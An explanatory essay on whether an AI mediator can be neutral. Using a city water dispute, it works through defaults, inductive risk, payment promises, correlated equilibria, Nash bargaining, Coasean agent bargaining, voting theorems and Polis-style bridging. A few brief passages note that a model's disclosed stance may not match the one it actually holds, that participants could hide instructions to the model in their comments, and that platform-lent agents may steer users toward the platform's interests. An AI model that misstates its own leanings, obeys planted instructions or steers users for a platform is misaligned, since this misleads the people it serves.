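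The professional rules leave room for this. The American Bar Association allows lawyer-mediators to give legal information, but not anything that a party might take as legal advice. In family cases where only one side has a lawyer, the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts tells mediators to consider the disparity, and lets them pause the session, bring in support or end the mediation. A mediator could also announce at the start that both parties will hear about any law that changes the sum. That rule is neutral in procedure, though in practice it helps only the tenant, since the landlord's lawyer already knows the law. The landlord can still object to the rule, but not on the grounds that the mediator made it up out of sympathy for the tenant.

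The mediator's policy moves $1,200 for a single pair. An AI mediator that followed the same policy in 10,000 cases would move $12 million, always in the same direction, whereas human mediators would at least differ from one another. A decision of that size looks more like legislation than mediation, and the council should make it, not the company's engineers.

### Three arguments that no design is free of values

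An argument against neutrality might establish any of three different conclusions: that somebody has to make a choice, that the choice favours someone, or that nobody could justify it to everyone it affects. Some critics think the search for a neutral design is hopeless because every design contains value judgements, but the arguments they rely on, about defaults, artefacts and evidence, prove less than people often suppose.

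Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the argument about defaults famous in *Nudge* (2008). The manager of a school cafeteria has to put the food in some order, whether fruit first, cake first or random, and the order affects what the children eat. In the city, perhaps 300,000 residents will never answer the mediator. It can count them as joining the pact, count them as refusing, or keep asking until they reply, which burdens people who would rather be left alone.

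This proves that somebody must choose a default, but whether that choice favours anyone depends on the case. In practice, defaults often matter a great deal because people don't get round to changing them. The default would hardly matter if everyone who stayed silent would opt out as soon as the pact bothered them.

Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is about who gains from the way people design things. Its most famous example is a set of low bridges on Long Island. Winner said the planner Robert Moses had built them to keep buses, and so poor and Black visitors, away from a public beach, but historians have since disputed that story. Winner's other main example doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and paid off only on large farms. The number of tomato growers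 in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the total crop grew.

Nobody had to dislike small farmers for this to happen, so the example shows that a design can favour some people even when its makers aim to be neutral. It can't show that every design does so to a degree that matters. In an AI mediator, ordinary details of the software can favour some people over others. Residents without smartphones lose out if they can take part only through a phone app, and people who take longer to make their point lose out if the mediator drops anything over 500 words.

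The argument about evidence comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific claim completely certain, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough to accept the claim, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted far more confidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a harmful mistake "inductive risk".

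Suppose the mediator has to decide whether to write "the reservoir can spare another 10 million litres a day" as a fact. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *a* the harm from stating it if it's false, and *b* the harm from leaving it out if it's true. Stating it has the lower expected harm when

(1 − *p*) × *a* < *p* × *b*, or *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The households fear an empty reservoir and think that wrongly stating the claim would be nine times as bad as wrongly omitting it, so they want at least 90 per cent confidence before it is included. The farms think the two mistakes equally bad, so they require only more than 50 per cent. If the evidence makes the claim 80 per cent likely, the farms want it in the text and the households want it out, though they agree about the evidence.

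In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probabilities and let other people decide what to do. LawZero divides the work in much the same way, with an estimator that supplies probabilities and people who set the thresholds. Rudner had expected this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports 80 per cent has accepted that 80 per cent is the right figure, and somebody had to decide when to stop checking it. In the water talks, the mediator could print "80 per cent likely" beside the claim, but it would still have to choose which of several thousand uncertain claims to put in a ten-page summary.

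Rudner's argument shows not only that somebody must set the threshold, but that evidence alone can't determine where to set it. But it doesn't prove that no threshold could be justified to both farms and households.

### Fair choices and declared positions

In football, one team has to start the match facing the sun, which favours the other team for 45 minutes. The players can all accept this because the captains toss a coin and the teams change ends at half-time. Designers of mediators can similarly settle unavoidable choices through a procedure that everyone can accept. The council could ask a random sample of residents which default they would want for people who don't reply. The farms and households could agree on how much confidence a factual claim needs to pass before anybody knows which claims will.

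This answers the critics who conclude that a result is unfair just because somebody made a choice, but it won't satisfy everyone. A farmer who believes that the old contracts settle the matter will reject any procedure that opens them to negotiation, however even-handed. On Patten's account this is to be expected, because neutrality rests on a value, and people who don't share that value have no reason to accept what follows from it. A mediator can probably be fair to all the parties even if they don't all agree that it is.

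Feminist philosophers of science have argued instead for making the choices visible. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway attacked the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. She argued that people always see from somewhere, and that others can hold them to account only if they admit where that is. Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) treats objectivity as a property of communities more than of individuals. A community is more objective when its members have public places to criticise one another's assumptions, share some standards, respond to criticism, and have roughly equal standing.

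A mediator following this advice might print a note on each draft: "This text starts from the existing contracts, counts silence as refusal, and states claims as facts only if they are at least 90 per cent likely." A household that thinks the contracts are the whole problem then knows which assumption to challenge. If the draft is labelled only "neutral summary", the household has to work out the assumptions itself.

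But disclosure can backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. With a language model, the disclosure could also be wrong, because it would describe the position the operator chose, and training may have left the model with a different one.

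Longino's conditions require more than a note, because people must also be able to object and get a response. This is a problem if the council sees objections to the mediator only through the mediator's own summary. The council could publish the objections unedited and pay a second company to summarise them with a different model. Where the two summaries differed, residents would at least know which original objections to read.

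## Choosing among agreements that all sides would accept

Even if the council publishes every objection, it may find several versions of the pact that everyone would sign, each better for some residents than for others. Asking who would sign doesn't help the council choose among them. Game theorists study this kind of choice using games small enough to solve by hand.

One such game comes from Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026). Two companies' AI agents need to negotiate, and each company must choose either free-form language (L) or a structured protocol (S) for its agent. The first company owns a powerful model and prefers L. The second pays more to process free-form language, so it prefers S. If they choose different formats, the agents misunderstand each other and both companies lose.

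| | Second company picks L | Second company picks S |
|---|---|---|
| First company picks L | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| First company picks S | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

The first number in each cell is the first company's payoff. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Matching on L and matching on S are both equilibria, because a company that switched alone would drop to −2. The city had a similar pair of equilibria in the water pact, where forecasts of 10 and 80 per cent were both self-fulfilling.

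In a third equilibrium, the companies choose at random. The first picks L with probability 7/12 and the second with probability 5/12. They fail to match slightly more than half the time, and each gets an average payoff of only 0.92. Both companies would therefore welcome a mediator that got them to match. Their combined payoff would be 8 with either format, but they disagree about which one the mediator should pick.

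### Promises that cost nothing

Suppose the mediator promises to pay 8 to any company that picks L while the other picks S. If the second company picks L, the first gets 5 by picking L and −2 by picking S. If the second picks S, the first gets 6 by picking L and 3 by picking S. The second company likewise gets 3 rather than −2 by picking L if the first picks L, and 6 rather than 5 if the first picks S. L is better for each company whatever the other does, so both pick it and the mediator never has to pay. The same promise in favour of S would make both companies pick S, again without the mediator paying anything.

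Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, prove the general result. A mediator wants each participant to have a clear reason to play its part in an outcome *z*, whatever the others do. The cheapest set of promises that achieves this pays out

k(z) = Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>x<sub>i</sub></sub> [U<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>−i</sub>) − U<sub>i</sub>(z)]

The price of *z* is the sum of the most that each participant could gain by departing from it alone. In an equilibrium nobody could gain this way, so the price is zero. Getting each company to pick its own favourite format would cost 10, because each would gain 5 by switching to match the other.

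The mediator has to be able to see what people choose, and people have to believe that the mediator would pay what it promises. For example, the council could promise $100 to everyone who joins the water pact if fewer than half the city joins. If residents trust the promise, at least half the city joins and the council pays nothing. But if only 400,000 join, the council owes $40 million.

Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that an interested party could use such promises to serve the community or itself. A firm that sells language-processing software could get the two companies to match on L for free and truthfully say that it had saved both from a costly mismatch, even though the second company would have preferred S.

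### A coin toss between the two

The mediator could instead toss a fair coin and recommend L to both companies on heads and S to both on tails. Each company would average 4. Neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation, because each knows the other received the same one.

This is a simple case of correlated equilibrium, an idea from Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). A mediator draws a combination of actions at random, using odds that everybody knows, and privately tells each participant only their own action. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes that these equilibria are much easier to compute than ordinary ones, which would help a mediator that serves a large population.

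Unlike the format game, an example with two farms on one canal shows why the recommendations should be private. If both farms hold back, each gets 6. If only one pumps hard, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both pump hard, the canal runs dry and both get 0. They can't just agree to hold back, because each would do better by pumping if the other held back. A coin toss to decide which farm pumps would give each an average of 4.5.

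A mediator can do better by choosing with equal odds among three plans: only the first farm pumps, only the second pumps, or neither does. A farm told to hold back can't tell whether the other was told the same. It expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 if it obeys and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 if it doesn't, so it obeys. A farm told to pump knows the other will hold back, so it has no reason to disobey. Each farm averages 5. The mediator achieves this by not telling either farm the other's instructions, so it can't be fully open with them until they have acted.

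A set of odds can be an equilibrium without being fair. In the format game, a coin that recommended L nine times out of ten would also be a correlated equilibrium, with average payoffs of 4.8 for one side and 3.2 for the other. Madmon and Tennenholtz prefer the fair coin because it gives both sides the same expected payoff without reducing the total.

It is harder to say whether the coin flip is neutral if one side needs the gain more. Suppose the payoffs are in thousands of dollars and the second company is a small cooperative, for which each dollar matters twice as much. If its dollars count double, L is worth 5 + 6 = 11, S is worth 3 + 10 = 13, and the coin flip averages 12. Someone who cares about need would therefore always pick S. The first company could object that need shouldn't decide the choice of a file format.

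The fair coin is a neutral procedure on either view. It is easiest to defend if the companies face the same choice often, because the wins then even out. But if a single toss fixes the format for 20 years and the cooperative can't survive on less than 4, losing the toss would put it out of business, even though its average outcome is 4.

### A ban that raises the total

Mediators can also change which choices are available. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two parties choose AI models to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. Left alone, both choose cheap models and the second adds the tool. If the platform forbids the tool, both still choose cheap models. Both would be better off using strong models without the tool than they are when left alone.

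| | First party | Second party | Total | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Tool forbidden | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 | 17.8 | 0.77 |
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 | 16.5 | 0.32 |

Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly judge outcomes by the total payoff, so they count the ban as an improvement. They add that a mediator could instead maximise the product of the payoffs, which also favours the ban, or minimise the squared gap between them, which favours leaving things alone. A rule that nobody may end up worse off excludes the ban, because the second party loses 0.05, and favours strong models. But each party would then have an incentive to switch back to a cheap model, and a mediator would have to pay out 1.74 to prevent this, according to the formula in *K-Implementation*.

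The second party's loss looks trivial beside the first party's gain of 0.72. In the model that produced these numbers, the tool costs 0.91 to run and adds only 0.24 to the contract's value, so banning it saves money. The second party uses the tool because it also moves about 8 per cent of that value to them. If the water mediator stopped households from checking what farms elsewhere charge for water, it could defend the ban with the same arithmetic, but the households would have good reason to be suspicious.

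Compensation would remove the objection. If the first party transferred 0.385 to the other after the ban, each would have 4.235, which is better for both than no intervention. But someone has to require the transfer, since the first party does better without it. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise the problem and suggest that designers could require improvements for everyone or penalise large individual losses.

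The paper also uses data from bargaining between real language models. When both sides can choose from 13 models, they settle on a pair that does rather badly. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models, excluding one older version, raises their combined payoff by about 11 per cent. A platform that sold those models could cite this gain as a public-interest reason for shutting out its competitors.

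### Three ways to divide a gain

Suppose the farms and the households can divide the benefits of a water pact in any way that satisfies

u<sub>1</sub> + 2u<sub>2</sub> = 12

where u<sub>1</sub> is the farms' payoff and u<sub>2</sub> is the households'. Each extra unit for the households therefore costs the farms two. The disagreement point is what each party gets if no bargain is reached. The table gives the division under three rules, first with a disagreement point of (0, 0) and then with one of (4, 0).

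| Rule | No deal gives (0, 0) | No deal gives (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 12, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Nash's solution | 6, 3 | 8, 2 |
| Equal gains | 4, 4 | 6.67, 2.67 |

Maximizing the total gain gives everything to the farms, because they lose two units for every one that the households gain. The households get nothing with or without this deal, so they have no reason to refuse it or to sign it. Choosing equal gains makes both sides better off, but the total is smaller.

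The mathematician John Nash proposed his solution in 1950. He looked for a rule that met four conditions:

- It leaves no available gain unused.
- It treats the parties alike if their positions mirror each other.
- It gives the same agreement if one side's payoff is in different units.
- It gives the same agreement if options that nobody chose disappear.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point (d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub>):

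(u<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>) × (u<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>)

In this example the first three conditions are enough to find it. If the farms' payoff is in units twice as large, 12 of the old units become 6, and the two payoffs must add up to 6. The two sides' positions are now symmetric, so each gets 3. In the original units, that is 6 for the farms and 3 for the households.

The condition about units prevents Nash's rule from taking need into account. If each unit matters twice as much to the households because they are poor, doubling their numbers to reflect this doesn't change the agreement. Nash intended this, since he didn't want the rule to depend on comparing one party's satisfaction with another's. The other two rules do depend on such comparisons, so before using them a mediator has to decide how much a litre for a garden counts compared with a litre for an orchard.

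Nash's solution also favors the side that would do better without a deal. The farms' old contracts guarantee them water even if talks fail, which is roughly what a disagreement point of (4, 0) represents. If a court cancelled the contracts before the talks, the farms would get 6 instead of 8. Without the contracts, if digging wells raised the farms' no-deal payoff from 0 to 4, it would be worth spending up to 2 on them, even if the city then signed the pact and nobody used the wells.

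A mediator that applies this rule has to estimate what would happen without a deal. An error in that estimate gives one side more water and the other less, even though the estimate looks like a factual forecast.

### Krier's proposal

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier wants AI agents to cut the cost of bargaining enough that people can settle many disputes that now need a law. Everyone would have a personal agent to negotiate for them based on their preferences. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would ask a high price for letting diesel trucks down the street. A delivery company's agent would then pay the family and its neighbours or choose another route. If somebody in labour needed to reach the hospital, the neighbours' agents would drop the price to zero. Krier describes the agents as a coordination device that produces a correlated equilibrium, because people can act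 on shared signals and contracts instead of guessing what others will do.

These agents are openly partial to their users, so any neutrality in the system has to come from the rules under which they meet. For a building project, homeowners might join a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they'd accept, and software would turn the figures into a single offer at one common price. Krier argues that members would then do best to answer honestly, because overstating their minimum could block the deal and wouldn't increase their payment. That is right for most members, but if the common price is the highest minimum entered, the person who enters it can raise the price by overstating. For such people, Krier also proposes a regular fee based on the price they claim.

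The economic idea behind this comes from Ronald Coase's article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which discusses a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose an extra steer destroys $3 of crops and earns the rancher $2. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he won't keep the steer. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give it up, and both gain. If the steer earned $5, the rancher would keep it whether or not he had to pay.

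Economists later called the general claim the Coase theorem. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will put a resource to its most valuable use no matter who holds the rights at the start. The starting rights still determine who pays. In the $2 case, the farmer pays $2.50 to be rid of the steer if the rancher has the right to let it roam, and nothing otherwise.

### Who starts with the right

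Who starts with the rights can also change the outcome, because people can't offer money they don't have. Suppose a truck driver saves $10 by using the family's street. The family wouldn't accept less than $15 to let the truck through, but can spare only $6 to keep it out. If the family holds the right, the driver won't pay $15 to save $10, so the truck goes around. If the driver holds it, the family can't offer the $10 needed to keep the truck out, so it uses the street. Bargaining costs nothing in either case, and neither outcome leaves a further trade that would help both sides.

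Krier accepts this. In one of the essay's examples, a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it (the endowment effect). It isn't clear whether an agent should correct for this or respect it.

Krier replies that the starting rights are "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with the rights that centuries of law have produced and let democratic politics change them. Agents wouldn't make that choice, but they could make it explicit and easier to renegotiate. Beginning with existing law has an advantage, because people plan their lives around it and markets need stable rules. But it isn't neutral in the water dispute, since the households' main complaint is that existing law gives the farms too much.

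To address inequality of wealth, Krier suggests vouchers that would guarantee everyone a capable agent for important matters, or a basic allowance of computing power to spend as they like. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) go further and consider giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A distribution passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own, which should be the case when everyone starts with the same budget and can buy the same things.

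In the city, equal budgets would stop rich residents from outbidding poor ones for water. But the 2,000 farmers would hold only 0.2 per cent of the currency, and many of their orchards would die. The farmers would say the auction had cancelled their contracts before bidding began. Equal budgets replace one disagreement point with another, and there are arguments that each is fair.

### Unequal agents

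Equal budgets may also matter less if some agents bargain better than others, a worry Tomašev and colleagues raise about their own proposal. Krier expects the problem to shrink as agents get cheaper, and observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. In two of the four parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some people its strongest model at the time and others its smallest. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the smaller model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

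The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with stronger agents rated theirs 4.05. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. These were colleagues trading cheap goods, so the size of the gap may not carry over to water rights. Still, a council couldn't rely on complaints to learn that some residents had worse agents. The comparison with phones is also less reassuring if a richer person can pay for a stronger model, or for more computing time on the same model.

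Good agents can also narrow gaps, and Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Inequality* (2025) that under the right conditions they could be a powerful equalising force. The tenant who didn't know that she owed less rent for months without heating would have gained a great deal from an agent that told her.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, share much of Krier's optimism about costs. They expect agents to search widely, negotiate for months without tiring and understand contracts that confuse people. They also think agents could make better matching systems practical by working out preferences that people would never have the patience to rank. But they stress that greater efficiency doesn't determine who receives the gains. Companies that learn more about each customer can charge what that customer is willing to pay, and the customer's agent may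 hide information in response.

Making bargaining easier can also create congestion. When AI lets people write job applications with almost no effort, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right person. In the city, a factory's agent could send every resident a new offer each hour. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees, limits and proof of identity. They also distinguish people's own agents from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its users and which may steer them towards what suits the platform. They want regulators to protect people's ability to use their own agents across platforms, but they leave open whether agents will make people better off overall or mostly move money from some people to others.

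A different objection applies even if bargaining is free and all agents are equally good. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers with AI, which reduces spending on one another's products. They would all gain from an agreement to automate less, but each gains more by staying out while the others comply, so the agreement fails. The water pact has the same weakness, since a household that ignores its limit still benefits from everyone else's restraint.

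The two companies choosing a format had no temptation to cheat on an agreement, so a mediator could get them to match without paying them. If each of a million residents could save $20 a year by cheating on a pact that everybody else kept, the formula in *K-Implementation* implies that securing the pact with promised payments would cost $20 million a year. Fines would cost less. Krier leaves the enforcement of contracts to the state, which would also forbid some dangers, such as engineered pandemics, no matter how much anyone offered to pay.

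Krier would have agents use prices only for some matters, such as delivery routes, and give each person an equal vote on community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood. The city's water could count as either kind of matter. In a market, a few large farms and factories could outbid most households, while in a vote the farmers would have only two of every thousand votes.

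## Turning many people's rankings into one decision

Before the city can vote on the pact, somebody has to decide how to count the votes. This is easy if there is one draft and residents vote yes or no. With three or more drafts, the mediator needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's rankings into one collective choice. These rules are arithmetic, so they seem goal-free. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, examines whether they can be neutral.

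### Equal treatment of people and of options

Voting theorists call a rule anonymous if it treats all people alike, so that the result stays the same when two people trade ballots. They call a rule neutral if it treats all options alike, so that swapping two options on every ballot also swaps them in the result. Both conditions are forms of procedural neutrality.

A rule that weighted each farm's vote by its land wouldn't be anonymous. A rule that kept the old contracts unless two-thirds of residents voted to replace them wouldn't treat the options alike, because the contracts could survive with 34 per cent of the vote.

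No deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same result for the same ballots, can treat people alike, treat options alike and always name one winner. The standard proof, given in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022), needs only two people and two options. Ana ranks A over B, and Ben ranks B over A. Suppose the rule names A. If the two options are swapped on both ballots, Ana ranks B over A and Ben ranks A over B. The rule treats options alike, so it must now name B. But the new ballots are also the old ones with Ana and Ben trading places, and the rule treats people alike, so it must still name A, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction follows if the rule starts by naming B.

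Larger electorates can have the same problem. Xia cites the economist Hervé Moulin, who showed that the three demands conflict exactly when the number of options can be written as a sum of divisors of the number of voters, not counting 1. A million voters could split evenly between two drafts, since 2 divides a million. But 1,000,003 is prime, so with that many voters some rule would meet all three demands for any realistic number of drafts.

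As Miller (1997) notes in *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate*, the city could break a perfect tie by giving one person a casting vote, which favours that person, or by letting one option win ties, which favours that option. It could also toss a coin, but then the ballots alone would not determine the result. Exact ties among a million people are rare, so the proof poses little threat to a working mediator. But it does show that a company cannot keep a promise to always reach a decision from the ballots alone while treating all voters and all options alike.

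### What three theorems rule out

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, when there are only two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that treats people alike, treats options alike and meets two further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states his theorem for rules that may declare a tie. The further conditions are that the rule accepts every combination of votes and that it is positively responsive, which means that when voters switch to an option, the result never moves against it and any tie breaks in its favour.

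A mediator that puts a single draft to a yes-or-no vote therefore has to use majority rule to satisfy all four properties. The theorem doesn't show that the majority's decision will be fair. The city's 2,000 farmers could lose their contracts if the other 998,000 residents voted to cancel them, even though every vote counted equally.

With three options, majorities can contradict one another. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and another C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method of combining rankings would avoid such trouble. According to his theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, no method for two or more people and three or more options meets all of these conditions:

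- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent collective ranking, possibly with ties.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
- There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.

So a mediator that ranks three or more drafts using only residents' rankings must break at least one condition, whether or not it has goals. Nearly all familiar voting methods break the fourth. This doesn't mean that collective decisions are meaningless or that somebody must be a dictator.

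Some patterns of preference rule out majority cycles. Suppose the drafts run from the mildest cuts for farms to the harshest, and each resident likes a draft less the further it is from her favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved that no cycle can then occur, and that with an odd number of voters the middle voter's favourite beats every other draft. Experiments with deliberative polls suggest that discussion can move people towards such a pattern by helping them agree on what they disagree about. A mediator might do the same, but it would then influence whether the city sees the dispute as farms against households or rich against poor.

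Another way around this problem is to use information about how much each person gains or loses. That requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, which Nash designed his bargaining solution to avoid.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that accept every combination of rankings, always name exactly one winner and allow at least three options to win. Any such rule either has a dictator or sometimes lets a person get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 15 people rank four options, which earn points according to their place in each ranking. Option *z* beats *x* by 52 points to 51. If one voter whose true ranking is *y*, *x*, *z*, *w* instead submitted *x*, *y*, *w*, *z*, then *x* would win by 52 to 51.

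A company that uses such a rule can't promise residents that voting honestly will always be in their best interest. People often vote honestly anyway, because they don't know enough about other people's rankings to work out a useful lie. AI may weaken that protection, since a resident's agent could predict how the neighbours will vote and work out which lie would help. Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice would remove the incentive to lie, but a draft that only the farmers put first would have a 1 in 500 chance of winning.

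### Nine people and three winners

Suppose nine delegates rank three drafts. Draft A keeps the farms' contracts, B trims them and pays compensation, and C cancels them. Four delegates rank A over B over C, three rank C over B over A, and two rank B over C over A.

| Rule | How it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices only | A 4, C 3, B 2, so A wins |
| Instant runoff | Drops the option with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to their next choice | B drops out, and C beats A 5–4 |
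| Pairwise majority | Compares the options two at a time | B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 |
| Borda count | 2 points for first place, 1 for second, 0 for third | B 11, A 8, C 8, so B wins |

All four rules treat the nine delegates alike and the drafts alike, yet they produce three different winners. Miller gets the same split from 100 voters and three British parties. Equal treatment can't settle which rule to use, so whoever chooses one has to rely on some other value.

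Plurality picks the option with the most first choices, so Draft A wins even though five of the nine delegates think it is the worst of the three. An instant runoff also depends on first choices, because an option with too few is eliminated early, but the winner must then beat its last rival among all the voters. Draft B is eliminated before that final round, even though it would have beaten either of the other drafts there.

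Pairwise majority, the basis of the Habermas Machine's voting rule, picks the option that more people prefer in each comparison, however mild their preference. If the four delegates who prefer A would lose their farms under B, and the other five only slightly prefer B, B still wins. The Borda count favors options with a high average position. It treats each step down a ranking as equally important, so two second places are worth one first place. This is a substantial assumption, because the rule doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

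The five delegates who dislike A could also defeat it under plurality if the two who prefer B voted for C instead. Once people learn to vote strategically like this, a rule may promote a different value in practice than it does on paper.

### Who writes the list

A mediator can change the winner by choosing which drafts the council sees, even if the votes are counted the same way. Without draft B, C beats A by 5 to 4 under every rule in the table, and without C, B beats A by the same margin. Under plurality, adding C to a choice between A and B changes the winner from B to A, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

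Adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner. Suppose the mediator adds two slightly worse versions of C, and all nine delegates rank them directly below C. With five options, the Borda count gives four points for first place and none for last, and C wins with 26 points to B's 23 and A's 16. A language model can write near-copies in seconds, and could easily do so without anyone intending to help C. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find no error.

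The order of votes can matter just as much. Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which each of three drafts loses to one of the others. If the council then votes on two drafts and pits the winner against the third, the third draft always wins. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that such cycles are normal when proposals differ along several dimensions, as water pacts do. Whoever sets the order of majority votes can then usually lead people from any proposal to any other.

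Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed list of options. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out that language models remove this restriction because they can write options that nobody has proposed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union to illustrate the drawback of a fixed list. Voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break, so no compromise could win, however many people would have preferred one.

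Their method uses a language model to predict how highly a person would rate any statement, based on what that person has written, and to write the statement that would best suit a group of a given size. To represent 100 people with five statements, the model looks for a statement that 20 of them would rate highly, judging it by the lowest rating among the 20. The procedure adds this statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the rest.

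Fish and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure that holds if the model does both jobs perfectly. If any 20 of the 100 people would all rate the same statement, even one that nobody has written, at or above some level, the procedure matches at least one of them to a statement that he or she rates at or above that level.

They tried the method on abortion policy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned the views of 100 US residents into five statements, and a new sample of 100 people each rated the statement matched to them. Eighty-four said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". This is a strong result on a divisive subject, though the model's predictions missed people's actual ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

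The guarantee does little for small groups. With a million residents and five statements, it protects only groups of at least 200,000. The list would need at least 500 statements to guarantee the farmers protection. In a sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) divide up the total length instead of the number of statements, so that a tenth of the people can claim a tenth of the words. In a 5,000-word text, the farmers could claim ten words, the same as if every resident got equal space.

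Boehmer and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for when the model makes mistakes, which weakens further as the mistakes grow. Their system beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. However, GPT-4o judged how well each statement suited each person, using a separate procedure, and nobody asked the people themselves. Boehmer and colleagues warn that a model's predictions or writing may favour some viewpoints, and that participants could hide instructions to the model in their comments.

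Newly written options aren't necessarily better than existing ones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses a measure of common ground under which a group with a given share of the voters can block roughly that share of the options. Statements that GPT wrote scored better on this measure than the winners under plurality, instant runoff and the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs. Winners under the Borda count, which could come only from the existing list, scored slightly better than GPT's statements.

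The city could also separate writing the candidate statements from choosing among them. *Habermolt* (2026), which studies AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, compares ten methods according to who does each. In one, a model writes 15 deliberately varied statements and the agents rank them. In another, the agents do both. If farms and households could add their own drafts, the company's model would no longer control the list, but either side could fill it with near-copies of its own drafts.

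### How bridging works

Bridging means favouring statements that win approval across groups which usually disagree. One well-known system that does this is Polis, an online platform that governments in Taiwan and elsewhere have used for consultations. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software arranges people on a map so that those who vote alike sit close together, then divides the map into a handful of groups. Christopher Small and colleagues, who developed Polis, described its measure of consensus across groups in 2021. The score of a statement *c* is

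score(c) = Π<sub>g</sub> (1 + A<sub>g</sub>(c)) / (2 + V<sub>g</sub>(c))

Here V<sub>g</sub>(c) is the number of people in group *g* who voted on the statement, and A<sub>g</sub>(c) is the number who agreed. The fraction is close to the group's rate of agreement, and the added 1 and 2 keep it near one half when few people have voted. Π means the software multiplies the groups' fractions together, so a statement can score low if one group strongly disagrees, even when the others support it.

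Suppose one group has 900 people and the other 100. If 90 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one agree with a statement, it scores 0.90 × 0.21 = 0.19. If 60 per cent of each group agree with a second statement, it scores 0.36 and ranks higher, even though 83 per cent of all participants agree with the first and only 60 per cent with the second. Polis still treats people alike in the technical sense that two people could swap their complete voting records without changing any score, but a vote from the small group changes the score much more than a vote from the large one.

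The score therefore depends heavily on how the software groups people. Suppose 95 per cent of households but only 1 per cent of farmers agree that the old contracts should end. If the farmers form their own group, the statement scores about 0.01, which gives them something close to a veto. If the software puts them in a group with 398,000 households, and the remaining 600,000 residents form the other group, the same votes produce a score of about 0.90 and the farmers have almost no influence.

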